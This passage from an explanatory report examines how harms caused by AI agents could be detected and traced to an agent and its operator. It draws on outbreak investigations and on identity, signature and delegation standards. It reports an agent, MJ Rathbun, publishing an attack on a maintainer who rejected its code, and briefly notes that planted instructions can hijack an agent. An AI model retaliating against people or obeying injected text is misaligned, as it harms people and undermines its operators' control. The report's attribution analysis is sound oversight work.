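The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for a reporting delay of up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The team also used each source separately to assign a phase to each month, and the results agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, but the state had at least one collision in every month.

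Some of this gap exists because the state's figures include minor collisions that no journalist would cover. But an early-warning system needs minor events too. Self-driving cars are also an easy case, since a crash has a known time and place and everybody can see which machine was involved.

Correcting for use gave a less certain result. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues read this as a sign that the incidents came from growing use rather than growing danger. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it might be noise.

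Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts must interpret the statistics to determine the phase. As a demonstration, they used news reports and their knowledge of the industry to identify when Waymo and Cruise began or stopped driving in California. The test was not blind, and they concede that it detects changes in where companies operate rather than in how dangerous the cars are.

The second proposal focuses on the rate of harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ask the analyst to define who is at risk, what exposes them, which events to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the amounts of harm and exposure separately for two successive periods.

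In their main example, they estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. They estimate that this happened in 2.4 million of 4 million conversations (60%) in 2024 and 4 million of 12 million (33%) in 2025. By these estimates, total harm grew even though the average conversation became safer. The figures depend heavily on applying OpenAI's data to every other company's chatbots, and the team's model gives only a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use rose.

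The same example shows how little reaches the news. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from a second news-based collection, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the millions of bad responses presumably led to no injury, so we wouldn't expect news reports of them, but anyone relying on the news would still have had almost nothing to count.

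Mengesha and colleagues warn that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-record chronic, diffuse and systemic harms. The spice outbreak is the kind of harm these databases would under-record.

Better corrections for underreporting wouldn't solve this problem. Multiplying reported cases to account for unreported ones requires some idea of how many there are, and a harm that nobody has connected to AI has no reports to multiply. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't identify new ways in which AI causes harm. An analyst would have to think of illnesses caused by purchasing agents before estimating how common they are. Even then, there is no obvious source for the number of illnesses or the number of purchases, and under the method's rules the analyst should abstain when a plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

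### Reporting a cause that nobody suspects

Adverse-event reporting would rely on people closer to the harm instead of journalists. Drug regulators already use it, collecting reports of suspected side effects from manufacturers, doctors and patients. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a similar system for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other companies could report other events voluntarily. Legal protection would encourage honest reports, and existing regulators would handle reports in their own fields.

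A reporting system could collect minor events and near misses that never make the news. It would still need data on how widely each agent is used, because 50 reports about a common agent may be less worrying than five about a rare one. Gailmard and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, along with the more basic problem that people can report an event only if they recognise it.

That second problem is much worse for agents than for drugs. A doctor who reports a side effect usually knows which drugs the patient took and can report a mere suspicion. In the spice case, the doctors don't know an agent was involved and the food maker doesn't know anyone got sick, so neither has anything to report. Mandatory reporting wouldn't help, since both could comply fully and still send nothing.

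The Vaccine Safety Datalink may be a better model. This US system uses health organisations' records of who received a vaccine and who later became ill. Analysts check repeatedly for a link between the two as data arrive, using thresholds that account for repeated testing, and no doctor has to suspect the vaccine first. Gailmard and colleagues cite the system as evidence that continuous analysis can detect problems faster.

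An equivalent for agents would require companies to record every purchase, schedule or repair an agent decided on, even when nothing went wrong. Officials could then check whether such decisions were involved in outbreaks or injuries unusually often, although that alone would not show which agent was to blame. The check would be much easier with vaccination records, which name the person who received the vaccine, than with a purchase order for spice, where officials would first have to trace the food patients ate back to the order.

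## How do investigators trace a harm to its source, and how often do they fail?

Once officials suspect that scattered illnesses share a cause, they ask the patients what they ate, trace the most likely foods back through company records and test those foods for the germ. From 2022 to 2024, US investigators named a source for 58% to 73% of the multistate outbreaks they recognised. They learned less often which batch carried the germ or how it got there.

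### Three kinds of evidence

CDC's *Key Findings* divides the evidence into epidemiologic, traceback and laboratory data. Epidemiologic evidence is a pattern among the patients, such as an unusually large share who ate the same food. Traceback evidence comes from using supply records to trace a product from the patients back to its source, and it is strongest when the records for several patients lead to the same company. Laboratory evidence is the outbreak strain recovered from a food, an animal or a factory.

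CDC calls a source "suspected" if only epidemiologic evidence supports it, and "confirmed" if traceback or laboratory evidence also supports it. Investigators can therefore confirm a source without finding the germ in the food. An outbreak with either kind of source counts as solved.

A 2026 outbreak of Cyclospora, a gut parasite, shows how investigators trace a harm to its source. Beach (2026), in *15 states now implicated in Cyclospora outbreak*, put the count at 21,393 cases by early August. The epidemiologic evidence came from interviews. Michigan officials assessed 190 patients who had eaten at the restaurant chain Taco Bell and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce there, according to CIDRAP's *Iceberg lettuce served at Taco Bell in 5 states linked to Cyclospora* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then traced the lettuce's supply routes back to one processor in central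 Mexico, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which said the traceback pointed to a single independent farm as the possible source.

FDA reported a positive test on the processor's lettuce, but after reviewing the sample it declared the result a false positive, according to Axios' *Cyclospora investigation still points to recalled lettuce, FDA says* (2026). As of July 19, no sample from any product had been confirmed positive, according to CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026).

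Stephen Ostroff, a former deputy commissioner of FDA, told Fortune that a lack of positive samples doesn't clear a supplier unless FDA has tested the specific lots under suspicion. He added that Cyclospora is notoriously difficult to find in food. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), published when the outbreak ended in September, attributes the outbreak to the processor's lettuce based on epidemiologic and traceback data. Under CDC's definitions, those two kinds of evidence are enough to confirm a source.

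### Comparing patients with healthy people

The 90% figure from Michigan is weak evidence by itself, because most people who eat at Taco Bell may well eat lettuce there. Investigators also need to know how often similar people who stayed healthy ate the same food. In a case-control study, they ask patients (the cases) and healthy people (the controls) about the same foods over the same period.

Suppose officials interview 40 of the 60 patients in the spice case and 80 healthy people of similar ages from the same places. The food maker has put the spice into a soup, a sauce and a frozen curry. Nobody suspects the spice yet, so the interviewers ask people which dishes they ate.

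| Food | Patients who ate it | Patients who didn't | Controls who ate it | Controls who didn't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curry | 12 | 28 | 16 | 64 | 1.7 |
| Any of the three products | 32 | 8 | 36 | 44 | 4.9 |

The odds ratio divides the patients' odds of having eaten the food by the controls' odds. For the curry, this is (12/28) ÷ (16/64) = 1.7, where 1 would mean no association. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of ratios that fit the data) runs from 0.7 to 4.1, so the study gives no good reason to suspect the curry. The same would be true of the soup and the sauce if similar numbers of people ate them.

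Now suppose someone reads the ingredient lists and groups the three products together. The ratio becomes (32/8) ÷ (36/44) = 4.9, with an interval from 2.0 to 12. The patients' answers are the same, but the link appears only when the products are grouped.

Investigators choose how many patients and controls to interview, so the share of sick people in the study doesn't measure anyone's risk, and they use odds instead. When an illness is rare, the odds ratio is close to the factor by which eating the food multiplies the risk.

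Poor memory weakens the measured link between eating the products and falling ill. If half the people who ate one of the three products forgot, whether or not they fell ill, only 16 patients and 18 controls would report eating any. The odds ratio would drop from 4.9 to 2.3, and the lower end of its interval would fall to 1.0.

Long questionnaires can also falsely implicate harmless foods. If investigators asked about 200 harmless foods and used the same 95% intervals, they would expect to link about five of them to the illness by chance.

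### Following purchases back to one supplier

Investigators can use supply records to test the suspicion that the interviews raise. FDA's *Foodborne Outbreak Response Improvement Plan* defines a leg of a traceback as the path from where someone bought the suspect food back to where it was produced. FDA can't follow every patient's purchases, so it has to choose which ones to trace.

*An Independent Review of FDA's Foodborne Outbreak Response Processes* (Hedberg, 2021) describes which patients are useful for tracing a suspected food to its source. Their bacteria closely match the outbreak strain, they remember their meals reliably, they ate the food only once or a few times, and they have a receipt or loyalty-card record to prove when they bought it. Investigators give priority to shops and restaurants where several patients bought the food.

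In the spice case, four legs might look like this:

| Where patients bought it | Product | Suppliers whose ingredients it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket in Ohio (3 patients) | Soup | Onions from A, beans from B, spice from N |
| Canteen in Texas (2 patients) | Curry | Onions from A, chicken from C, spice from N |
| Shop in Georgia (2 patients) | Sauce | Onions from D, tomatoes from E, spice from N or O |
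| Supermarket in Maine (2 patients) | Soup | Onions from D, beans from B, spice from N |

Only N, the cheap new spice supplier, appears in all four. O is the old supplier, whose spice the factory was still using up when it made the sauce.

This evidence is stronger when each leg leaves fewer possible suppliers. Suppose an investigation has four independent legs and 20 possible suppliers. If each leg narrows the list to three, the expected number of suppliers that appear in all four by chance is 20 × (3/20)^4, or about 0.01. If each leg narrows the list only to ten, the expected number is 20 × (10/20)^4, or 1.25, and at least one innocent supplier would probably appear in every leg. Large suppliers are especially likely to be wrongly suspected. One that sells to 60% of shops would appear in four random legs about 13% of the time.

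Each leg of a traceback often covers a long period. Hedberg reports that the FDA frequently asks a shop or restaurant for two weeks of records if the FDA knows when the patient ate there, and three weeks if it knows only when the patient fell ill. If several patients used the same shop, the request may cover a month. The period can grow with each step back along the supply chain. If a shop restocks a food quickly, the contaminated delivery may be one of many within that period.

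Even a good traceback may not find the exact source of an outbreak. When red onions caused a Salmonella outbreak in 2020, FDA followed four traceback legs from ten restaurants and shops, which together accounted for 26 patients. All four led to the same producer, Thomson International. Two legs, each starting from four places, gave detailed information about possible lots and fields, but the other two, each starting from one place, gave little. FDA therefore identified the producer but not the lot or field.

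Traceback can also shift suspicion away from the obvious source. CDC's *Summary of Possible Multistate Enteric (Intestinal) Disease Outbreaks in 2024* describes an uncommon type of Salmonella that infected people who kept pet snakes. The snakes seemed an unlikely shared source because they belonged to different species, came from different sellers and had often lived with their owners for a long time. Investigators traced the rodents fed to the snakes, which, like the spice, few patients would have thought to mention, and found that two distributors had supplied the shops. Limited testing of rodents did not find the outbreak strain. After one major supplier changed its safety procedures, no patient reported a purchase linked to it.

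### When the first suspect is wrong

In 2008, US officials wrongly blamed tomatoes for a Salmonella outbreak with about 1,500 known cases. An early case-control study had found an odds ratio of 5.6 for raw tomatoes, higher than the 4.9 in the spice example. But the investigators reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2011 that their tomato tracebacks never converged on a source. Studies of patients who had eaten at the same restaurants pointed to jalapeño peppers instead. Laboratories later found the outbreak strain in jalapeños in Texas and in serrano peppers on a Mexican farm.

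Salsa often contains both tomatoes and peppers, and people may remember only the tomatoes. Better genetic fingerprinting alone probably wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it can show that patients share a strain but not which ingredient carried it.

German officials made a similar error in 2011, during an E. coli outbreak that sickened more than 3,800 people and killed more than 50. In May, Hamburg authorities announced that they had found harmful E. coli on Spanish cucumbers. Further tests showed that it was a different strain, and the source of the outbreak turned out to be sprouts.

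Interviews had made cucumbers look like a plausible source of the illness. In one German case-control study, 88% of the patients remembered eating cucumbers and only 25% remembered sprouts. The investigators solved the problem by relying less on memory. They studied 152 people who had eaten at one restaurant in ten groups, and used their orders and the kitchen's recipes to work out who had received sprouts. All 31 people who fell ill had received them. The investigators also published their account in the New England Journal of Medicine.

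The investigators then traced the restaurant's sprouts through a distributor to one producer, whose deliveries could explain all 41 clusters with known trading connections. But they never found the outbreak strain on seeds from the suspected lot.

Both teams recovered by finding groups of patients who had eaten in the same place. The spice case might have fewer such groups, because many patients would have eaten supermarket food at home. Investigators would have to rely on purchase records and ingredient lists, as those in Germany relied on recipes.

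### How often investigators name a source

CDC's summary for 2024 and CDC's *Summary of Possible Multistate Enteric (Intestinal) Disease Outbreaks in 2022* give the best recent success rates for outbreaks that cross state lines. The percentages in this table are shares of the real outbreaks:

| Stage | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible multistate outbreaks that CDC investigated | 149 | 203 |
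| Real outbreaks | 79 | 62 |
| Solved | 46 (58%) | 45 (73%) |
| Solved with a confirmed source | 27 (34%) | 28 (45%) |

Investigators solved 60% of the real outbreaks they recognised in 2023 and 73% in 2024. The rise is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because it came mainly from recognising fewer real outbreaks. Investigators solved almost the same number in 2024 as in 2022.

Some of the 141 possible outbreaks excluded from the 2024 figures may have been real. CDC treats a possible outbreak as real once officials find something that links the patients, such as a shared food or shop. If the patients shared only an ingredient that nobody asked about, their outbreak could stay among the 141. The success rate also excludes outbreaks that nobody noticed.

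"Solved" outbreaks vary widely in how certain and specific the identified source is. In 2024, 17 of the 45 solved outbreaks had only a suspected source. Eleven came from backyard poultry, a well-known hazard that investigators can suspect early. In another, investigators blamed fresh pico de gallo, a chopped salsa, but never identified the contaminated ingredient. The equivalent in the spice case would be to blame only the curry, which would protect some customers but leave the soup and the sauce on sale.

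Success rates are lower across all reported US foodborne outbreaks, most of which are local. In CDC data, investigators identified the agent (the germ or toxin that made people ill) in 47% of these outbreaks, the food in 43% and a contributing factor in 26%. A contributing factor is a food preparation practice, such as undercooking, that let germs get into the food, grow or survive. These figures don't show how often investigators identified all three in the same outbreak. They reflect effort as well as difficulty, since health departments have limited staff and may not investigate a small outbreak thoroughly.

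The 26% figure is the closest measure of how often investigators learn why an outbreak happened, but its successes include cases where investigators found that chicken was undercooked without learning why.

### Forty groceries

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009) tested how well company records would support a traceback, which the success rates above don't show. Auditors from the US health department bought ten kinds of food, including milk, flour and tomatoes, in each of four cities. They then asked each company in the supply chain where it had got the product, stopping when they reached a farm or the US border, or when a company couldn't answer.

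Auditors tried to trace 40 products and followed five of them through every stage. For 31 others, they could identify only the companies that had likely handled the product, and for the remaining four they couldn't identify even those. Three of the five they fully traced were cartons of eggs that had gone straight from a farm to a shop, so they fully traced only two of the other 37 products.

The success rate of real tracebacks may differ from this 12.5%. The auditors chose the foods for variety and warned that the results didn't apply to the whole food supply. Electronic records have also become more common since they did the work in 2007. And they traced only one purchase of each product, whereas investigators in an outbreak can trace several and compare them, so a list of likely companies for each purchase may be enough to reveal a common supplier.

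In other ways the test was easier than a real traceback. The auditors knew exactly what they had bought and when, and had the package in front of them. They also replaced three products when the shops that sold them didn't respond.

Missing lot codes were a major obstacle. Among the companies the auditors interviewed, all 21 retailers and 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage firms kept no lot information. The law did not require them to. It did require companies to keep contact details for those who supplied, received and transported their food, but 70 of 118 (59%) could not provide all of these details. A quarter of the managers who answered had never heard of the requirement. Some managers had to search through large piles of paper or several systems that did not connect a delivery to its sender.

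Mixing was harder to fix because it was part of how the facilities did business. Of 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 mixed food from more than ten farms, and almost half of those used 100 or more. Daniel Levinson, then the department's inspector general, told Congress that one batch of flour in the test contained wheat from more than 100 farms. He said FDA would have had to contact all of them if that flour had made someone ill. A company that grinds and blends spices from many growers would create the same problem.

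Some evidence disappears before investigators can find it. Hedberg estimates that 9 to 24 days pass between taking a patient's sample and sequencing the bacteria, so officials usually can't link a case to a cluster until two to four weeks after the patient ate the contaminated food. In the outbreaks he reviewed, 48% to 100% of everyone who eventually fell ill was already sick by the time officials recognised the outbreak. Fresh produce is often gone by then, and investigators struggle to reach a farm before the harvest ends.

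Most companies respond quickly once FDA asks for records. In a series of requests from 2019 and 2020, the median response time was no more than two days, though some responses took as long as 14. Hedberg also found delays in how FDA issued the requests, which went through several parts of the agency. Dried spice lasts longer than lettuce, so investigators tracing the spice might still find a sack to test.

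### The food traceability rule

A US rule would address the missing lot codes, but nobody has had to follow it yet. Congress ordered it in section 204 of the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act. The rule applies to companies that make, process, pack or hold foods on a special list, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*.

Companies must keep specified information about seven kinds of tracking event:

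- harvesting
- cooling before the first packing
- first packing
- the first receipt on land of seafood from a fishing vessel
- shipping
- receiving
- transformation, which includes processing, mixing and repacking

The traceability lot code connects these records. A company assigns one when it first packs a crop, first receives seafood from a vessel, or transforms a food. Companies that only ship or receive the food must keep the existing code and record it. An investigator could therefore start with the code on a restaurant delivery and work back without guessing which of a month's deliveries to trace. Companies would normally have to provide their records within 24 hours of a request, and during an outbreak they would usually have to provide them in a sortable spreadsheet.

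Companies originally had to comply with FDA's food traceability rule by January 20, 2026. FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress then directed it, in the 2026 funding act, not to enforce the rule before July 20, 2028. Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*, says the act also tells FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in tracking by lot. He considers this instruction a bigger threat than the delay because, in his view, the lot code is the only part of the rule that would make tracebacks faster.

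Marler, a lawyer who represents many victims of the 2026 Cyclospora outbreak and so has an interest in the issue, says the traceback took weeks. He attributes much of the delay to records between the packer and the restaurants that probably lacked a matching lot code, though he infers this gap rather than documenting it. But the inspector general's auditors, who had no stake in a lawsuit, ran into the same obstacle.

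The Food Traceability Rule may become narrower before it takes effect. *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026) reports that FDA plans to exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue of $250,000 to $1 million. An exempt restaurant could stop one leg of a traceback at its first step, where investigators need to match a patient's meal to a delivery. The Safe Food Coalition, by contrast, asked Congress in August to end the rule's delay, citing the Cyclospora outbreak, according to *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* (Beach, 2026).

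As of early December 2026, the earliest enforcement date is still July 20, 2028. Temporary government funding expires on December 11, and Marler expects the next funding bill to determine whether the instruction about flexibility survives.

The rule wouldn't help much in the spice case even if FDA enforced it now, because FDA's list includes fresh herbs but not dried spices. The food maker's supplier would not have to assign a traceability lot code to its sacks, so investigators would depend on whatever records the companies had kept voluntarily or under older rules.

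### How losses compound

A traceback can fail at several stages, so the overall chance of success can be low even when each stage usually succeeds. Suppose that investigators of outbreaks like the spice case have a 70% chance of success at each stage they reach: recognising that the illnesses belong together, identifying the food, tracing it to the right supplier, and finding the batch. They would complete all four stages in about 24% of outbreaks (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

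Perfecting one stage would raise the overall success rate only modestly. If lot codes let investigators find the batch every time they reached the supplier, the overall rate would rise from 24% to 34%. To succeed half the time, investigators would need a success rate of about 84% at each of the four stages. One very weak stage can keep the overall rate low even if the others are strong. For example, three stages at 90% and one at 12.5% give an overall rate of 9%.

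The calculation is exact only if each rate is measured among the outbreaks that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying rates from separate studies can give the wrong result because success at different stages may be correlated. For example, a company that keeps good delivery records probably keeps good batch records too, which would make complete success more common than the product of the separate rates.

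Eight state and local health departments investigated 306 foodborne outbreaks between 2014 and 2016, mostly at restaurants. They identified the agent in 82%, the food in 53% and a contributing factor in 82%. They identified all three in only 35%, which is close to the result of multiplying the three rates. These departments did better than the national figures, perhaps because they took part in a voluntary programme for detailed inspections of the places where outbreaks occurred.

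In the same outbreaks, investigators who made at least two visits to the restaurant had an estimated 44% chance of finding all three facts, compared with 18% for those who made none. More visits may not have caused all of this difference, because investigators may return more often when they already have a promising lead.

### From the source to the decision

Two older cases show that investigators can trace a harm to its source and still learn little about the decision behind it. In both cases somebody intended to hurt people, unlike in the spice case, but the tracing had similar limits.

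In 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with Salmonella after eating at ten restaurants. Investigators connected the illnesses to the restaurants but found no supplier or food common to all ten. Health officials initially blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. About a year later, a criminal investigation of a nearby religious commune established that some of its members had caused the outbreak deliberately, and police found a matching strain there. The health investigators' full account appeared in JAMA in 1997.

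The interviews and supply records had located the outbreak correctly, but they contained nothing about a plan. People who knew about the plan eventually revealed it. Such a disclosure is less likely in the spice case, because the food maker's staff may not know that their agent's choice of supplier was connected to the illnesses.

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking poisoned Tylenol, a brand of painkiller. Investigators identified the product within days, and the manufacturer recalled it nationwide. The bottles came from more than one factory, so investigators concluded that someone had tampered with them after they left the factories. Despite this quick and effective tracing, nobody has ever been charged with the killings.

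FDA sometimes looks beyond the source. Hedberg describes its root cause investigations, in which specialists examine a company, its products and its surroundings to find out how germs reached fresh produce and spread. In the spice case, they might ask how the supplier dried and stored its crop. They would not ask why the food maker bought that supplier's spice, because they would be investigating only the cause of the contamination.

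The records that the traceability rule requires have the same gap. They follow lots from one company to the next, but they don't record why a buyer chose one supplier over another. A perfect traceback in the spice case would end with the batch, the supplier and the food maker that bought from it. FDA would not need to ask whether a clerk or an AI agent made the choice, because the answer would not change which food to recall.

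## How can an action in the world be tied to a particular agent and its operator?

The supply records in the spice case end with the food maker's purchase order. An investigator trying to find out whether an AI agent placed the order, which agent it was and who told it to has to start from that order and any other evidence outsiders hold. This evidence usually identifies only a company or an account. Several technologies could help investigators trace actions further, but as of late 2026 none in general use connects an agent's action to the person who authorised it.

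### What outsiders hold

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The buying company, the date and the price | Whether a person or an agent chose the supplier |
| Payment | The account that paid and, through the bank, its owner | Who or what decided to pay |
| Email | The sender's address and style of writing | Whether a person or an agent wrote it |
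| Web request | A network address, the time and a label for the software | Who rented the server, and whether the label is true |
| Instructions to a hired worker | The account that posted the job and how it paid | Whether a person or an agent ran that account |

A complete attribution would connect the action to four things:

- the instance, meaning the particular running copy of the agent
- the model and version on which it ran
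- the operator
- the human principal, the person on whose authority the agent acted

In the spice case, the operator is easy to find because the food maker's name is on the order. Investigators could tell from the model version whether agents at other firms might share a flaw. The human principal might be a purchasing manager who told the agent to cut costs.

One credential rarely covers all four. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that every copy of a model has the same model-level identity, while a certificate for a running process shows which process made a request but not what instructions it had. They cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. At a firm that shares keys, the login record for the spice order may show only that the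 purchasing department's key was used, not who or what used it.

### The search for an unknown operator

When an agent acts through its own accounts, even the operator can be hard to find. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him.

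Early signs suggested that the account belonged to an agent. In the post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile displayed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which users of the agent software OpenClaw favour. But a person could easily have faked the emoji.

The account's public activity was better evidence. In his series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says a reader showed him how to extract the activity data from GitHub, the site where the agent submitted code. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This suggested that software was running the account but did not indicate whose it was.

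Shambaugh then asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove it was, they could send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the sender controlled the account, but wouldn't reveal their name.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. By the operator's account, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The AI Incident Database lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

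The operator's confession did not establish who decided to publish the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. He had no activity logs beyond GitHub, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their role. The operator stayed anonymous, and was found only because they chose to respond.

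### Identifying a model from its writing

Shambaugh also compared writing styles. The agent's posts had typical features of AI text, such as frequent dashes and headers, while the operator's post had spelling mistakes. The operator's post also had curly apostrophes instead of the agent's straight ones, which suggested that a person had written it in a word processor. These clues helped to distinguish the person's writing from the agent's but did not show which model the agent used.

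Software can sometimes identify which model wrote a text. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It named the right source for 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% for random guessing. The differences between the models' texts persisted after another model rewrote or translated them.

That accuracy applies to a choice among five known sources. An investigator would face many more models, customised versions of them, and text that people had written or edited. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when most of the text comes from other sources. Suppose a suspect model wrote 100 of 10,000 emails that suppliers received. A classifier that caught 97 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 99 emails the model didn't write, so about half of its matches would be wrong.

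Even a correct match to a model wouldn't identify the operator, since a popular model has millions of users. A purchase order that contains only a product code, a quantity and a price also gives a classifier almost no evidence of which model wrote it.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent could instead carry an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system a unique ID linked to information such as documentation of the system, past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

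One proposal for agent IDs gives the example of an agent that starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. After victims complain, police take the IDs to the companies running the sub-agents and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The proposal acknowledges that police might trace the calls through network addresses anyway, so in this example the IDs might only save time.

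An ID is useful as evidence only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing cryptography can make all three harder, but it can't stop a user from lending an ID or copying an agent's text by hand into a new instance, which would then not be linked to the original agent. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

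*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. Because this is a separate step, the agent's ID doesn't have to name anyone. The paper compares this to car licence plates, which lead to a driver through a registry.

The closest tool in use for tying an action to an agent and its operator is the agent card in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google created to let agents work together. The card lists an agent's name, skills and web address. But Otsuka and colleagues note that operators write their own cards and nobody else has to check them, so a dishonest operator can publish a false one.

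### Signed web requests

Some agents already attach a signature to each request they send to a website. The company providing the agent keeps a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key at a web address, so the website can check the signature. Gupta reports in *Verify an AI Agent* that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI use the method in production. Elimelech reports in *web-bot-auth* that Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel also check signatures. The method is not yet a formal standard, but an internet standards group published a working draft on September 1, 2026.

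The draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from that web address signed certain parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. If the food maker used another company's agent service, the signature would probably lead to that service.

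The signature may not cover the order either. The draft lets agents leave the body of a request unsigned, which normally contains the purchase details. The supplier might then be able to prove that a certain service's agent had contacted its website, but not that the agent had ordered 40 sacks of spice.

A slow outbreak also makes signatures harder to check. Companies are supposed to remove old keys from the published list, so a supplier could check a signature months later only if it had saved both the key and the signed request. A missing signature isn't evidence of anything, since most requests are unsigned.

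### Delegated credentials

A service can also record whose authority an agent is using. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. The program receives a token and presents it with each request. In a newer version, the token identifies the user and the agent separately, so the service can see that an agent acted and for whom.

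This works for one step, such as a purchasing manager authorising an agent to use a supplier's website. It fails when that agent passes part of the task to a second agent, which passes it to a third. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the standards in April 2026 and found no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain verify that authority traces back to the original human. Sardianos and colleagues repeated the finding in August.

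No widely used token carries a verifiable record of the whole chain of delegation. Services also describe permissions differently, so they can't automatically check whether an agent has passed on more authority than it received.

The final request in a chain can have a valid credential even though nobody can trace it to a task that a person approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "attribution gap" and argues that these requests are more dangerous than ones without credentials because they look legitimate.

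The most common agent protocols do little to tie an action to a particular agent and its operator. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases and ordering systems. It can use OAuth, but *AIP* (2026) points out that this identifies only the last agent in the chain and doesn't record how that agent received its authority. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a tool call also carries no verifiable reference to the consent behind it, and the records end up scattered across separate tools.

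According to Sardianos and colleagues, MCP has no built-in audit function, and A2A offers only an identifier for matching related messages. A2A also hides each agent's internal workings by design. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that a company that hands a task to another company's agent can't verify what that agent does with its data. The food maker would face this problem with the second firm's document check.

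Companies can add the missing information themselves. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system whose developers did this by passing a case number through every step, though they had to rework every tool's interface. This is much harder when the tools and agents belong to several firms.

### Signed payment authorisations

Agent commerce comes closest to recording what a human wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", which Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes as signed digital credentials that record what a user has authorised an agent to do. The agent, the shop and the payment companies can all refer to the same mandate.

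Suppose a manager at the food maker signed a mandate to buy up to 500 kilograms of ground spice below a certain price. An investigator could show that the manager had authorised such a purchase. But the mandate wouldn't show why the agent chose that supplier, which the manager might never have heard of. A firm that pays its suppliers by ordinary invoice might not create a mandate.

AP2 was still in "early pilots" in July 2026, according to Lumar's *AP2*, a page tracking the protocol. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, which is basing new specifications on AP2 and a similar framework from Mastercard. Mastercard had completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand by April 2026, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

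### Customer checks

Banks must verify their customers, so investigators can often trace a payment to a real person or company even if the agent used a false name. Companies that host models or rent out servers also hold account and billing details, and some check identity more thoroughly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API.

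These checks identify whoever opened the account, who may not be the person using it. Each provider's checks also cover only its own customers, and an operator like MJ Rathbun's may use several providers.

### Hard cases

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on a private computer, where no host logs the calls or checks the customer. The 2024 ID proposal suggests a free automated service for issuing IDs in this case but leaves the details to future work. A careful operator could choose not to use an ID. An investigator would then have to look for the agent's dealings with others, such as a bank, a telephone company or a supplier.

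Stolen credentials are worse than missing ones because they point to an innocent party. Otsuka and colleagues add that an attacker can take control of an agent by planting instructions in text the agent reads, while all its credentials remain valid. In the spice case, the trail would correctly lead to the food maker's agent even if an outsider had steered that agent to the supplier. Sardianos and colleagues would therefore let investigators name a responsible person or company only if independent records from separate organisations support the claim.

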